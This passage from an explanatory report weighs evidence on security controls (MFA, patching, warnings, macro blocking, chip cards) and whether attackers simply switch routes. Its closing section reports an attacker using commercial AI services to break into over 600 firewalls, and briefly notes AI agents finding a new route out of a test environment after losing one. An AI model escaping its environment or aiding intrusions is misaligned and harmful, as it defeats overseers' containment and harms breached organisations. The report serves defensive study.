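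When nearly every firm has a control, comparing firms with and without it is less informative, because the few without it are likely to be unusual in other ways. Marsh therefore looked at how thoroughly firms used each control. Firms that ran endpoint detection on more of their machines had fewer breaches, with a further reduction for each additional 25 per cent of machines covered. This steady pattern is somewhat better evidence than a yes-or-no comparison, although well-run firms probably also have higher coverage.

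Incident planning ranked among the best controls for avoiding a breach, even though a plan for what to do after a break-in closes no attack route. Marsh attributes this to rehearsals, which expose weaknesses that firms then fix. Firms that hold rehearsals may also be better run in general, or good planning may let them contain an intrusion before it becomes a claim. In these last two cases, the plan would prevent few or no break-ins, so a high ranking doesn't by itself show that any control on the list prevents them.

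If better controls prevent compromise, claims should become rarer as more firms adopt them. The evidence from insurers is mixed. Coalition's rate of claims rose by 3 per cent in 2025, but the average loss fell by 19 per cent to $116,000, so the cost per policyholder fell by about 17 per cent. Coalition (2026) also reports that 86 per cent of businesses refused to pay a ransom, and suggests that backups and response plans made this possible.

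Part of the reason may be that patching servers and closing ports do little to stop someone from tricking an employee into paying a false invoice. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) shows that email account compromise and fraudulent money transfers made up 58 per cent of claims.

Larger firms saw a different trend. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that large customers of the insurer Chubb made about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, down from 15 in 2024, while the average cost of their claims nearly doubled. Better security could explain the drop in claims, but so could higher deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer pays). Firms with higher deductibles would stop claiming for some small losses, which would reduce the number of claims and raise their average cost even if the number of break-ins stayed the same.

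Insurers' profits are weaker evidence still. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers paid out, on average, 29 per cent less of their premiums in claims and related costs than the market did. The paper attributes this partly to the controls these insurers require and partly to their choice of customers. But some insurers would do better than others by luck, and an insurer that turns away risky firms lowers its own claims without preventing break-ins at those firms.

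### Why these comparisons miss displacement

The same thing can happen with attackers, and none of these studies would detect it. Each compares protected firms with unprotected ones, or days when a firm was better protected with days when it was worse protected. These comparisons can show whether a firm is safer than its neighbours, but not whether its protection made them less safe.

Marsh's results for fast patching illustrate the problem. Suppose 240 of 1,000 firms patch within seven days, which matches the 24 per cent in the 2023 data. In a year, 1 per cent of those 240 have a claim, compared with 2 per cent of the other 760. (The two rates are invented, but they give Marsh's ratio of 2.) That makes 17.6 claims in total. If attackers don't switch targets, all 1,000 firms would have had the slower firms' 2 per cent rate without fast patching. There would have been 20 claims, so fast patching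 prevented 2.4.

Now suppose that attackers move on to someone else. Without fast patching, there would still have been 17.6 claims, spread evenly at 1.76 per cent. Fast patching would have lowered the rate to 1 per cent for the firms that did it and raised it to 2 per cent for the rest, preventing no claims overall. Marsh's ratio would be 2 in both cases. A larger sample or better adjustment for selection wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because they produce identical data.

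The more careful studies have the same limitation. Nagle and colleagues' model includes a term for each day that absorbs anything affecting all companies at once. This would include attackers turning to new targets after many firms close their ports. Gandal and colleagues' method takes other firms' incident rates as given, even though those rates could depend on how many firms have the controls.

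Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026), which covers Europe and the UK, shows that the frequency of claims is at a five-year low for medium-sized and large businesses but rising sharply for small ones. This may be displacement, with criminals moving to easier victims as larger firms improved their defences. Chubb may also have taken on riskier small customers, or small firms may have become more likely to claim. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare whole industries or regions where firms adopted a control at different times, and count break-ins at every firm, including those that never adopted it.

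## Experiments and account-level studies

Researchers can rule out selection effects by choosing at random which organisations get a security control, because the groups then differ only by chance. Most such experiments in security have tested warnings. Researchers warn the owners of some vulnerable machines, leave other owners alone for a while and see who patches. The best evidence on MFA isn't randomised, but Microsoft and Google can see when an attacker enters the right password, so they have a good idea of what would have happened without a second factor.

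### Microsoft accounts with and without MFA

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* that MFA lowered the risk of compromise by 99.22 per cent. They studied business accounts on Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for organisations, and all six worked for Microsoft.

Microsoft can't simply count compromised accounts, because a user who notices an intruder may just change the password and tell nobody. Instead, specialists reviewed a sample of accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. They confirmed 1,525 compromises among accounts with MFA and 15,195 among accounts without it. The team then scaled up these counts with the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use for things people under-report, such as drug use. In simplified form:

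estimated compromises = confirmed compromises ÷ share of all compromises that reviewers confirmed

Using random samples, the team estimated that share at about 2.6 per cent for accounts with MFA and 0.2 per cent for accounts without it. This gave a total of about 59,000 compromised accounts with MFA, or 0.0079 per cent of all accounts with MFA, and 7.1 million compromised accounts without it, or 1.0071 per cent of all accounts without MFA.

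Much of the gap comes from the scaling. The confirmed counts differ by a factor of ten, and the multipliers widen the difference by another factor of twelve. If reviewers had confirmed the same share of compromises in both groups, the estimated reduction would have been about 91 per cent. Meyer and colleagues don't explain how they recognised compromised accounts in the random samples, so the multipliers are hard to check. Selection is also a problem, because employers decide which accounts must use MFA, and employers that require it probably take other precautions.

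The team's second result largely avoids both difficulties. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, they found 7,861 with MFA where an attacker had definitely tried the password. MFA stopped 98.6 per cent of these attacks. Without MFA, an attacker with the right password would probably have got in, so this figure doesn't need a comparison group. Text-message codes failed in 1.66 per cent of cases, and Microsoft's Authenticator app in just under 1 per cent.

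### How protection falls against determined attackers

Microsoft's figures combine all types of attacker. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Google and New York University, separates them. It studies login challenges, in which Google asks for extra proof of identity when a login looks suspicious. Many challenges use the same second factors as MFA, but Google also presents them to users who haven't turned MFA on.

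The researchers collected three sets of hijacking attempts from early 2018 and looked back at how each attempt had ended. For bots, they sampled 300,000 logins that Google's software had flagged as automated. For bulk phishing, they started with 400,000 accounts whose working passwords criminals had stolen. They looked for later logins that shared tools or resources, a sign that one attacker was using several accounts, and found 50,867 challenges served to phishers. The targeted set had only 453 challenges, on 214 accounts that Google had already identified as victims. For each type of challenge they calculated:

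prevention rate = 1 − (challenges passed ÷ challenges served)

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (± 9 points) |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (± 6 points) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% (± 7 points) | too few cases |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Stating the phone number on file | 100% (± 16 points) | 26% | 50% (± 20 points) |
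| Stating the last login location | 100% (± 28 points) | 10% | too few cases |

Text-message codes failed against 4 per cent of phishing attempts and 24 per cent of targeted ones, while phone prompts failed against 1 and 10 per cent. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that prompts do better because they show the location and type of device behind the login, which gives the user a chance to notice something wrong. A text message contains only a code, which may stay valid for hours, and an attacker may persuade the phone company to hand over the victim's number.

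The 100 per cent for bots slightly overstates the protection, since some bots only test whether a password works and never try the challenge. The rates are also per challenge, and an attacker can try again. Successful targeted attacks involved up to nine challenges. If text-message codes stop 76 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, they will stop all of three attempts only 44 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76). Real attempts probably aren't independent, because a user who has spotted one trick may be more alert to the next. Even so, the protection per victim is likely to be lower than the table suggests. When Doerfler and colleagues counted whole accounts, they found that Google's defences had kept phishers out of 92 per cent.

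### Phishing that defeats a second factor

A phisher can get past most second factors by relaying them. The victim types a password into a fake login page, and the attacker immediately enters it on the real site, which sends the victim a code. The victim types the code into the fake page too, and the attacker has a few seconds or minutes to use it.

A security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps, prevents this by checking the website's address before responding, so a fake page gets no response, however convincing it looks. Passkeys, which keep a similar secret on a phone or computer, make the same check and should resist the same trick. The technical argument for security keys is much stronger than the field evidence. In Google's data, they stopped every attack, but the sample was so small that the margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points, and only two of the targeted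 attacks involved accounts with keys.

According to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood*, a later analysis by Marsh found that organisations with phishing-resistant MFA were 9 per cent less likely to suffer a breach than those with other kinds of MFA. That is a small difference for a technology that should block a whole class of attack.

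### Why organisations gain less than accounts

MFA ranked last among the controls compared in Marsh McLennan's 2023 report, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. In that comparison, organisations that required MFA for all remote logins, administrator accounts and critical data were about 1.4 times less likely to have an insurance claim or notify their insurer of a possible one. Microsoft's estimate, expressed as the same kind of ratio, is 127.

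Part of the explanation is that intruders have other ways in. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, Secret Service Detail SafePay Ransomware Tactics* (2026) describes a ransomware group with about 600 victims that usually enters with stolen credentials or through known flaws in internet-facing devices. MFA could hinder logins with stolen credentials, but it doesn't fix flaws in the devices.

The arithmetic suggests that this alone could account for most of the discrepancy. Verizon found credential abuse somewhere in 39 per cent of breaches, and as the first step in 13 per cent. If MFA prevented 99 per cent of all breaches involving credential abuse, and no attacker switched to another route, total breaches would fall by about 39 per cent, a ratio of 1.6. If it prevented only those that began with credential abuse, the ratio would be 1.15. Marsh's 1.44 lies between the two, though the comparison is rough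 because Verizon's breaches are several years more recent than Marsh's claims. A control can therefore protect accounts very well and still have a modest effect on an organisation's total risk.

Marsh prefers a different explanation, incomplete rollout, which could also matter a great deal because an attacker may need only one unprotected account. If a firm has 1,000 accounts that independently face Microsoft's estimated risks, at least one compromise over the five months is almost certain without MFA. With MFA on every account, the chance is about 8 per cent. If 50 accounts lack MFA, the chance rises to 44 per cent, even though the expected number of compromised accounts is still 94 per cent lower than with no MFA at all.

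Firms have practical reasons for leaving gaps in MFA. Google (2019) reported that 38 per cent of users in an experiment didn't have their phone with them when challenged, and an IT department that gets enough complaints may start granting exemptions. However, the 1.44 figure is for organisations that claimed to require MFA in all three places. Incomplete rollout can explain it only if many of them had gaps they didn't report or didn't know about.

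In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour suggest that Marsh's clients may also be large organisations that attract more capable attackers. This probably contributes, but it can't explain much by itself, because even against targeted attacks, text-message codes gave 76 per cent protection, which is equivalent to a ratio of about 4.

Confounding may have distorted Marsh's ratios too. The ratio was 1.25 for MFA on remote logins, but 0.85 for MFA for administrators and 0.84 for MFA on critical data. A ratio of 0.85 would mean that requiring MFA for administrators made a claim about 18 per cent more likely. Marsh interprets ratios below 1 as no discernible effect, but a more likely explanation is that the firms that adopted MFA were those with more to lose or with insurers that insisted on it. If selection or chance could make a useful control look harmful, it could also have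 pushed the combined figure well below the true effect.

Other attack routes and incomplete coverage seem the most likely explanations, because each can produce a gap this large even if neither company's data is badly wrong. Marsh's question is more relevant to an organisation choosing what to do first, although its answer is less reliable.

### Randomised warnings about vulnerable machines

Unlike the MFA studies, the notification trials used random assignment. Researchers ran one of the clearest in 2014 after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. Three weeks after the disclosure, they scanned the internet and identified 4,648 contacts responsible for vulnerable machines. They emailed a random half of the contacts on 28 April and the rest on 7 May, then rescanned the machines every eight hours.

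| Time since the first emails | Contacts already warned | Contacts not yet warned |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% had begun patching | 10.8% had begun patching |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

A gap this large between randomly assigned groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. After eight days, the emails had led roughly one extra contact in eight to begin patching. However, a contact with hundreds of vulnerable machines counted as having begun after fixing just one. The second group got its own warning after nine days and soon caught up, and both groups levelled off at around 57 per cent. The trial therefore can't show whether warnings cause more patching in the long run or only make it happen sooner.

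The study also didn't measure whether the warnings prevented any compromise. The researchers recorded attacks on a few other networks they could monitor, where seven attackers succeeded against twelve machines, but they didn't track break-ins among the contacts they had warned or left unwarned. The first attack they saw came less than a day after disclosure, so some machines patched in May could have leaked their secrets weeks earlier. Only about 10 per cent of the sites known to be vulnerable replaced their encryption certificates, which they needed to do in case someone had copied the keys.

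Some of the same researchers then tested how best to word and deliver a warning. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues contacted thousands of organisations about problems such as industrial control systems exposed to the internet. They varied whom they contacted, how much detail they gave and whether they translated the message, and compared the results with a control group. Detailed emails sent directly to the network's listed contact worked best and significantly increased the number of fixes. Most recipients still did nothing, many of the others fixed only part of the problem, and reminders made no difference. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran an experiment on more than 24,000 web domains to find out why warnings had so little effect.

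### CISA's ransomware warnings

A CISA pilot applies the same idea to flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use. According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, regional staff phone or email the owner of a vulnerable device, identify the device by model and internet address, and advise on fixing it. The pilot began with 93 organisations running a flawed version of Microsoft's Exchange email server, and CISA announced that this first round had already shown that the model was effective.

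CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* reports that the agency sent 1,754 notifications about vulnerable devices in 2023. Later scans indicated that owners had patched, shielded or disconnected the device in 852 cases, or 49 per cent. CISA did not report results for a comparison group of owners it hadn't warned.

In the Heartbleed trial, the patching rate among unwarned contacts after eight days was two thirds of the rate among warned ones. If the same were true of CISA's notifications, the warnings would have caused only about 270 of the 852 fixes. The real number could be higher, because a phone call from a government agency is harder to ignore than an email from a university, and owners who had overlooked an old flaw for months may not have been about to fix it without a warning. CISA also says the pilot makes incidents less likely and raises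 the gangs' costs, but it reports no count of intrusions to support this.

CISA may have some of the data needed to test whether fixing these devices reduces later intrusions. Under a separate programme, it warns organisations when it learns of early ransomware activity on their networks, before the criminals lock any files. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA's 2024 Review Highlights Major Efforts in Cybersecurity Industry Collaboration* reports 2,131 of these warnings in 2024. CISA could check how many of the 902 owners who left their devices unfixed later received one, compared with the 852 who acted. Owners who act promptly are probably more careful in general, so a better test would be to phone a random half of the owners first and count later intrusions in both halves.

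### A decisive trial

Cost is one reason why researchers rarely randomise a control and then follow intrusions. Serious compromises are uncommon, so a trial needs a great many organisations. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

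p₁ and p₂ are the yearly rates of compromise without and with the control. If the control lowers the rate from 1.5 per cent (about the rate of claims among Coalition's customers) to 1 per cent, each group needs about 7,700 organisations followed for a year. A trial of warnings would need far more, because most recipients would have acted anyway or won't act. If a warning leads one organisation in eight to adopt the control, as in the Heartbleed trial, each group needs more than half a million organisations.

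Experiments also face an ethical problem. Researchers who find a dangerous flaw in the control group can hardly leave it unreported for a year, and reporting it makes the two groups more alike.

An insurer or a government could avoid many of these problems by offering the controls to everyone and deciding by lottery who gets them first. It would need to install the controls itself, for instance by providing security keys for every account and patching listed flaws within three days. To keep detection equal, one outside team would monitor all the organisations with the same tools, without knowing which had the controls, and would count every compromise regardless of how the intruder got in. Analysts would compare the groups as originally assigned, including organisations that later switched the controls off, because excluding or regrouping them would reintroduce selection bias.

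The lottery should also have two stages, so that the trial can detect displacement. The first stage would assign whole regions or industries to have none, half or nearly all of their organisations protected. In the half-protected groups, the second stage would choose which organisations get the controls. Comparing protected and unprotected organisations within those groups would show whether the controls make an organisation safer than its neighbours. Comparing the unprotected ones with organisations in groups where nobody had the controls would show whether attackers had moved on to them. The total for each group would show whether compromise fell overall. The trial would need more organisations than the formula suggests, since those in the same group tend to suffer the same attacks. It would still miss any attackers who switched to targets in another country.

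## What attackers do when a route is closed

No trial of that kind exists, so the evidence on displacement comes from theory about the resources attacks require, and from a few cases in which a company or a whole industry closed one route for nearly everyone. Attackers do switch routes, sometimes within months. It is much harder to establish how many blocked attacks then succeed by another route.

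### Why attackers reuse old exploits

An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of a flaw. It takes skilled work to build one, but using it on one more machine costs almost nothing. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, based a theory of mass attackers on this difference. Their attacker earns money from each machine an exploit opens, and the supply of such machines shrinks as owners patch:

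machines still vulnerable after t years = machines vulnerable at the start × e^(−λt)

If owners patch 90 per cent of the remaining vulnerable machines every six months, a flaw that starts on a million machines is still on 10,000 after a year. An attacker with a working exploit therefore has little reason to build another.

A second exploit pays only if it opens enough machines that the first one can't. Ignoring running costs, the model implies that a new exploit is worth:

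value = yearly income per machine × extra machines opened ÷ (λ + δ)

The last term, δ, is the rate at which the attacker discounts later income. Suppose a new flaw would open 100,000 extra machines worth $1 a year each, and δ is 0.1. If owners take six months to patch 90 per cent, the exploit is worth about $21,000. If they take one month, it is worth about $3,600. An attacker who had to spend $10,000 to build it would do so only in the first case. These amounts are invented, but they illustrate why fast patching by everyone might discourage attackers from building the next exploit as well as ruin the current one. This is a good theoretical reason to expect only partial displacement.

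The formula also implies that attackers gain nothing from a second flaw in a software version they can already break into, because it gives them access to no additional machines. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that mass attackers would use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and replace their exploits slowly. That would help explain why attackers have tried only about 6 per cent of published flaws. This selectivity also weakens any test of defences that picks flaws at random. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* makes this objection to the study behind the 99 per cent figure for Cyber Essentials, because the study used a random sample of 200 flaws, whereas attackers choose theirs by weighing effort against results.

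The researchers tested their predictions on attacks that Symantec, an antivirus company, had detected on more than a million machines over up to three years. Each of their 2.3 million observations paired an earlier attack with a later one. If attackers avoid work, the later attack should usually use the same flaw as the earlier one, sometimes a flaw in a different version of the software, and almost never a different flaw in the same version.

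Attackers most often reused the same flaw in all four types of software studied. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 per cent still involved the same exploit. In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, a first version of the work, Allodi and Massacci (2015) found that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it.

The evidence for the rest of the predicted order was less clear. The order held for plug-ins, but results for server software were mixed, and results for Internet Explorer contradicted it until the researchers excluded one pair of flaws. The exploits for those two flaws were almost the same code, so the second took almost no work to build. That explanation fits the theory well, but the researchers found it only after seeing the data.

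The data is also old, collected in 2013, and it records attempted attacks rather than compromises. Mandiant's more recent finding that first use comes, on average, a week before the patch suggests that at least some attackers now replace their exploits quickly. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people who can write reliable exploits could also explain the pattern. Whether the limit is effort or skill, attackers should be slow to move to new flaws as long as exploits are hard to produce. The model treats an attacker who can exploit everything as the special case in which a new exploit takes almost no effort.

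### How displacement changes the benefit

The calculation for Australia's first four controls has a more general form that applies to any route:

net fall in compromises = s × c × (1 − d)

- s is the share of compromises that use the route.
- c is the fraction of those compromises that closing the route blocks.
- d is the fraction of blocked attacks that succeed another way.

With s = 0.31, Verizon's share for exploited software flaws, and illustrative values of c = 0.8 and d = 0.5, compromises fall by 0.31 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or about 12 per cent. If no blocked attacker succeeds another way (d = 0), they fall by about 25 per cent. If all blocked attackers do (d = 1), compromises do not fall. The assumed value of d therefore affects the result as much as Verizon's measured share does.

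Counting patched machines would overestimate c, because some machines are patched only after attackers have already got in. d can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It would be above 1 if attackers forced to change methods found a better one, and below 0 if closing the route drove some attackers out of business and so prevented their other attacks too.

Attackers who switch to another route and attackers who switch to another victim both count towards d, but only the second group shifts the harm to other organisations. Suppose 310 of 1,000 compromises would have used a route, and closing it blocks 248 of them. In 30 per cent of the blocked cases, the attacker gets into the same organisation another way. In another 20 per cent, the attacker breaks into an easier target instead, as some AI-assisted attackers have done. The organisations that closed the route suffer 174 fewer compromises, but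 other organisations suffer 50 more, so the total falls by only 124.

### Microsoft blocks macros from the internet

For years, criminals emailed Office documents containing malicious macros, small programs that the Essential Eight also restricts, and persuaded people to click the button that let the macros run. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block XL4 macros, an old type used in Excel, by default, and in February 2022 that it would do the same for the more common VBA macros. Because the change applied to Office users everywhere, criminals had few unprotected users left to target, and most displaced attacks had to move to another route.

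Criminals quickly switched from macros to other file types. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* compares email campaigns in October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66 per cent, while those using Windows shortcuts or container files (such as ISO and RAR, which hold other files) rose by nearly 175 per cent. The use of shortcuts alone rose by 1,675 per cent. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using ISO files had started using them after January 2022.

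Container files let attackers get around the VBA block. Windows labels files that come from the internet, and Office refuses to run macros in a labelled document. When someone downloaded a container, Windows labelled the container but not the document inside, so Office treated the document as local. Attackers could also leave out the document and put a malicious program directly in the container. *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* (Wixey) reports a similar shift in data from Sophos, another security company, including a move to obscure formats such as ARJ and LZH. Because the two companies' data agree, Proofpoint's figures are less likely to reflect only its own customers.

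Microsoft withdrew the VBA block in July 2022 after customer complaints and reinstated it later that month, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. Much of the measured fall therefore came before the block was fully in place, which is surprising if attackers avoid work until their old methods fail. Criminals may have moved early because they knew the change was coming and the alternative was easy, since putting a file in a container takes far less effort than building an exploit for a new flaw. If so, the case fits the theory, but it also shows that closing a route achieves little when an easy substitute is available.

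These figures give only a rough estimate of d. Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns using VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, so the monthly count fell by about 49. Whether the 175 per cent rise in the other file types made up for this depends on how many campaigns used them at the start. If 28 did, the rise would have added 49 campaigns, enough to replace all the lost VBA campaigns. If 10 did, it would have replaced about 36 per cent of them. XL4 campaigns also fell, so the share of all lost campaigns that was replaced would be lower in both cases.

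Even a full count of campaigns wouldn't determine d, because d depends on how many attacks succeed. If criminals replaced every macro campaign with a shortcut campaign of the same size, and the shortcuts infected half as many people, d would be 0.5. Proofpoint counted campaigns, not infections, and its counts depend heavily on a few large groups. For example, use of XL4 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active that month.

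Microsoft then closed the substitute route too. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that the company fixed the labelling problem in November 2022 and that prominent criminal groups used fewer ISO files afterwards. It also reports that by then, criminals who broke in by email had replaced predictable methods with ones that changed rapidly. Constant experimenting presumably takes more work than sending the same kind of document for years, so the two closures may have reduced compromise even though criminals kept sending the emails. Email phishing also made up a smaller share of Mandiant's cases after 2022, which is consistent with a reduction, but the share may have fallen only because other routes grew.

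### Chip cards and online fraud

Payment card fraud has a longer record and is better measured, because banks count the money criminals steal. It isn't computer intrusion, so the figures don't apply directly, but the problem of displacement is the same. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a criminal can copy onto a counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copy useless. Chips don't protect online purchases, where a criminal needs only the card's details.

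To encourage the use of chip cards, the US card networks made shops without a chip terminal bear the cost of fraud from October 2015 if the customer's card had a chip. Chip transactions rose from under 5 per cent of in-person debit and credit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) calculates that counterfeit fraud on debit cards, on the networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, fell from 9.0 cents per $100 spent in person in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but was back up to 9.1 cents by 2021.

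Chips would have looked successful in a study that ended in 2017 but not in one that ended in 2021, because counterfeit fraud rebounded. It probably rebounded because the route never fully closed. US cards kept the magnetic stripe, which passes its data to the card reader unencrypted, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Counterfeit Cards Persist* (2025). Criminals copied stripes with devices hidden in cash machines and fuel pumps, then made cards with a deliberately damaged chip so that the terminal would read the stripe instead. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

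Some criminals also switched to lost or stolen cards. Fraud with these cards on the same US networks rose from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100 between 2015 and 2021. A chip doesn't stop a thief who has the card, and these networks didn't require a PIN. They also stopped requiring signatures in 2018, so not all of this increase is displacement.

Most displacement should appear in online fraud, which surged in many countries after they introduced chips. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no such surge in the US. On the same networks, the rate rose from 14.3 cents per $100 spent online in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before most payments used chips, and then by less than 2 cents over the next two years. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because they could still exploit the magnetic stripe, and that US companies already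 had better tools against online fraud than companies in other countries had when those countries switched.

Between 2015 and 2017, counterfeit fraud fell by 2.4 cents per $100 spent in person, and online fraud rose by up to 2 cents per $100 spent online. If online fraud would have stayed flat without chips, and people spent about the same amount in person as online, d could be as high as 0.8. But if online fraud would have kept rising as it had before 2015, chips added nothing to it and d was about zero. Nobody observed what would have happened without chips, so we can't tell from these figures which conclusion is right.

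This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of the overall benefit. Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting’s Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud* reports that counterfeiting made up 44 per cent of US card fraud in 2015. According to Fox Business' *Why U.S. Counterfeit Credit Card Fraud Is Down 75%*, Visa found that the value of counterfeit fraud at all US merchants fell by 46 per cent between December 2015 and March 2018. Multiplying these figures gives a 20 per cent fall in total card fraud if no criminals switched to another kind. The fall would be 4 per cent if d was 0.8.

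Whether Visa's figures show fraud moving from one merchant to another depends on how it was split at the start between merchants with and without chip terminals. The 75 per cent fall in the headline presumably refers to merchants that had installed the terminals. If they originally suffered $80 of every $100 of counterfeit fraud, the fall would leave them with $20. Since the total fell to $54, fraud at the other merchants would have risen from $20 to $34, meaning that about a quarter of the $60 of blocked fraud had moved to them. If the merchants with chip terminals had started with only $50 of the $100, fraud at the others would have fallen too, from $50 to about $42.

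*New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) reports that in-person debit card fraud on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks fell between 2021 and 2023, while online fraud kept rising. The online increase could be late displacement from in-person fraud or the continuation of an old trend.

After the surge in online fraud, Australia and France brought their rates down with measures such as stronger identity checks for online payments. They had already closed the counterfeit route much more thoroughly than the United States did. In both countries, criminals' move to online fraud delayed part of the benefit of closing that route but didn't cancel it. Payment companies had an advantage that most defenders lack, because criminals had few other ways to misuse a card.

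### Would faster updates stop targeted attackers?

Displacement should be greatest among targeted attackers, because they can't simply switch to an easier victim as a card thief can. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to find another way into that ministry. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) studied what these attackers use, drawing on more than 500 public reports about 86 advanced persistent threat groups, many of which work for governments.

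The groups used new flaws less often than their reputation suggests. Of 352 campaigns between 2008 and January 2020, 162 used at least one software flaw, and 119 of those used only flaws that were already public. The other 43, or 12 per cent of all campaigns, used at least one flaw before it was made public. The true share may be higher, because the count omits campaigns that nobody discovered. Different groups also used many of the same flaws, which suggests that even well-funded attackers save effort when they can.

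The researchers then asked how many campaigns would have succeeded against organisations that updated at different speeds. They chose five common programs, including Java, Microsoft Office and Adobe Flash Player. For each month, they worked out which version an organisation would have had installed under each updating policy and checked whether any campaign could have attacked it. Most reports gave only the month of an attack, so the researchers calculated each result twice, first assuming that updates came before attacks in the same month, then assuming that updates came after.

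| Updating policy | Campaigns that could have succeeded | Updates over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every new version, at once | 22–58% | 360 |
| Every new version, after 1 month | 58–64% | 357 |
| Only to fix published flaws, after 1 month | 61–67% | 44 |
| Every new version, after 3 months | 72–75% | 350 |
| Only to fix published flaws, after 3 months | 74–76% | 44 |
| Every new version, after 7 months | 86–88% | 337 |
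| Only to fix published flaws, after 7 months | 85–86% | 44 |

Di Tizio and colleagues report that waiting a month to update multiplied the odds of compromise by 4.9. The probability rose by a smaller factor, 2.6, from 22 to 58 per cent. These figures assume that immediate updates always arrived before the month's attacks. If they always arrived after the attacks, the probability of compromise with immediate updates would have been no lower than 58 per cent.

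The results support prioritising updates more than they support installing them quickly. An organisation that waited a month and updated only to fix published flaws would have been almost as safe as one that installed every new version with the same delay, and would have done about an eighth of the work. Skipping updates that fix no known flaw seems to add little risk, at least for organisations that can't update immediately.

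However, the study replays old attacks against hypothetical defences. It counts a campaign as failed if an update would have blocked it, but the group might have sent another exploit or stolen a password instead. In effect, the method sets d to zero. Lewis expected advanced attackers to find new techniques once simple ones failed, so faster updating might also have led to more zero-days.

Flaws played a part in 46 per cent of the campaigns, so a rough estimate from the formula can set s at 0.46, as if every campaign were equally likely to succeed. On the favourable assumption, an organisation that updated at once instead of after three months would cut the share of successful campaigns from 72 to 22 per cent, which makes c about 0.69. Compromises would then fall by 32 per cent if every blocked group gave up, and by 6 per cent if d were 0.8. On the unfavourable assumption, c is only 0.22,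 and compromises would fall by 10 per cent even without displacement.

The study's counts suggest that d is high for these groups, although the study doesn't measure it. Reports on 190 of the 352 campaigns mentioned no software flaw, and 130 of those 190 campaigns involved emails written to deceive particular people. A group that encounters a fully updated machine already has another method that it or its peers use regularly.

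## Attacks carried out by or with AI systems

Studies of displacement usually record the attacks that reached a victim, but seldom what the attacker tried before or after. Some recent intrusions involving AI are better documented. A criminal who used commercial AI services left working notes on an open server. The criminal mostly failed against patched systems and moved on to easier ones. AI companies also log what their models do in tests. A group of AI agents that lost one route out of a test environment found another within two days.

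### More than 600 firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a campaign by a Russian-speaking person or small group who was probably after money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The administrator login pages on these devices were open to anyone online, with weak passwords and no second factor. AWS saw no use of a software flaw in the firewalls.

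AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools, and AWS thinks a campaign of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. The firewalls held passwords that let the attacker into the networks behind them. At several organisations the attacker copied the entire database of account credentials, then targeted the backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before locking files.

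The notes also list several published flaws that the attacker tried to exploit, mostly without success. Some owners had patched the software or closed the port, and others ran a version that the flaw didn't affect. The AI services produced accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when something unexpected happened, and looked for easier targets instead.

This doesn't quite show that patching kept the attacker out. According to the notes on one confirmed victim, its most important systems were well protected, but the attacker had already broken into the organisation. That still counts as a compromise, and good security inside the network only limited the damage. The controls that could have prevented the 600 entries were hiding the login page from the internet and requiring a second factor. AWS doesn't report how many organisations escaped because they had one of these, but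 it is reasonable to think either would have stopped this attacker, because the attacker failed at almost everything harder than guessing a password.

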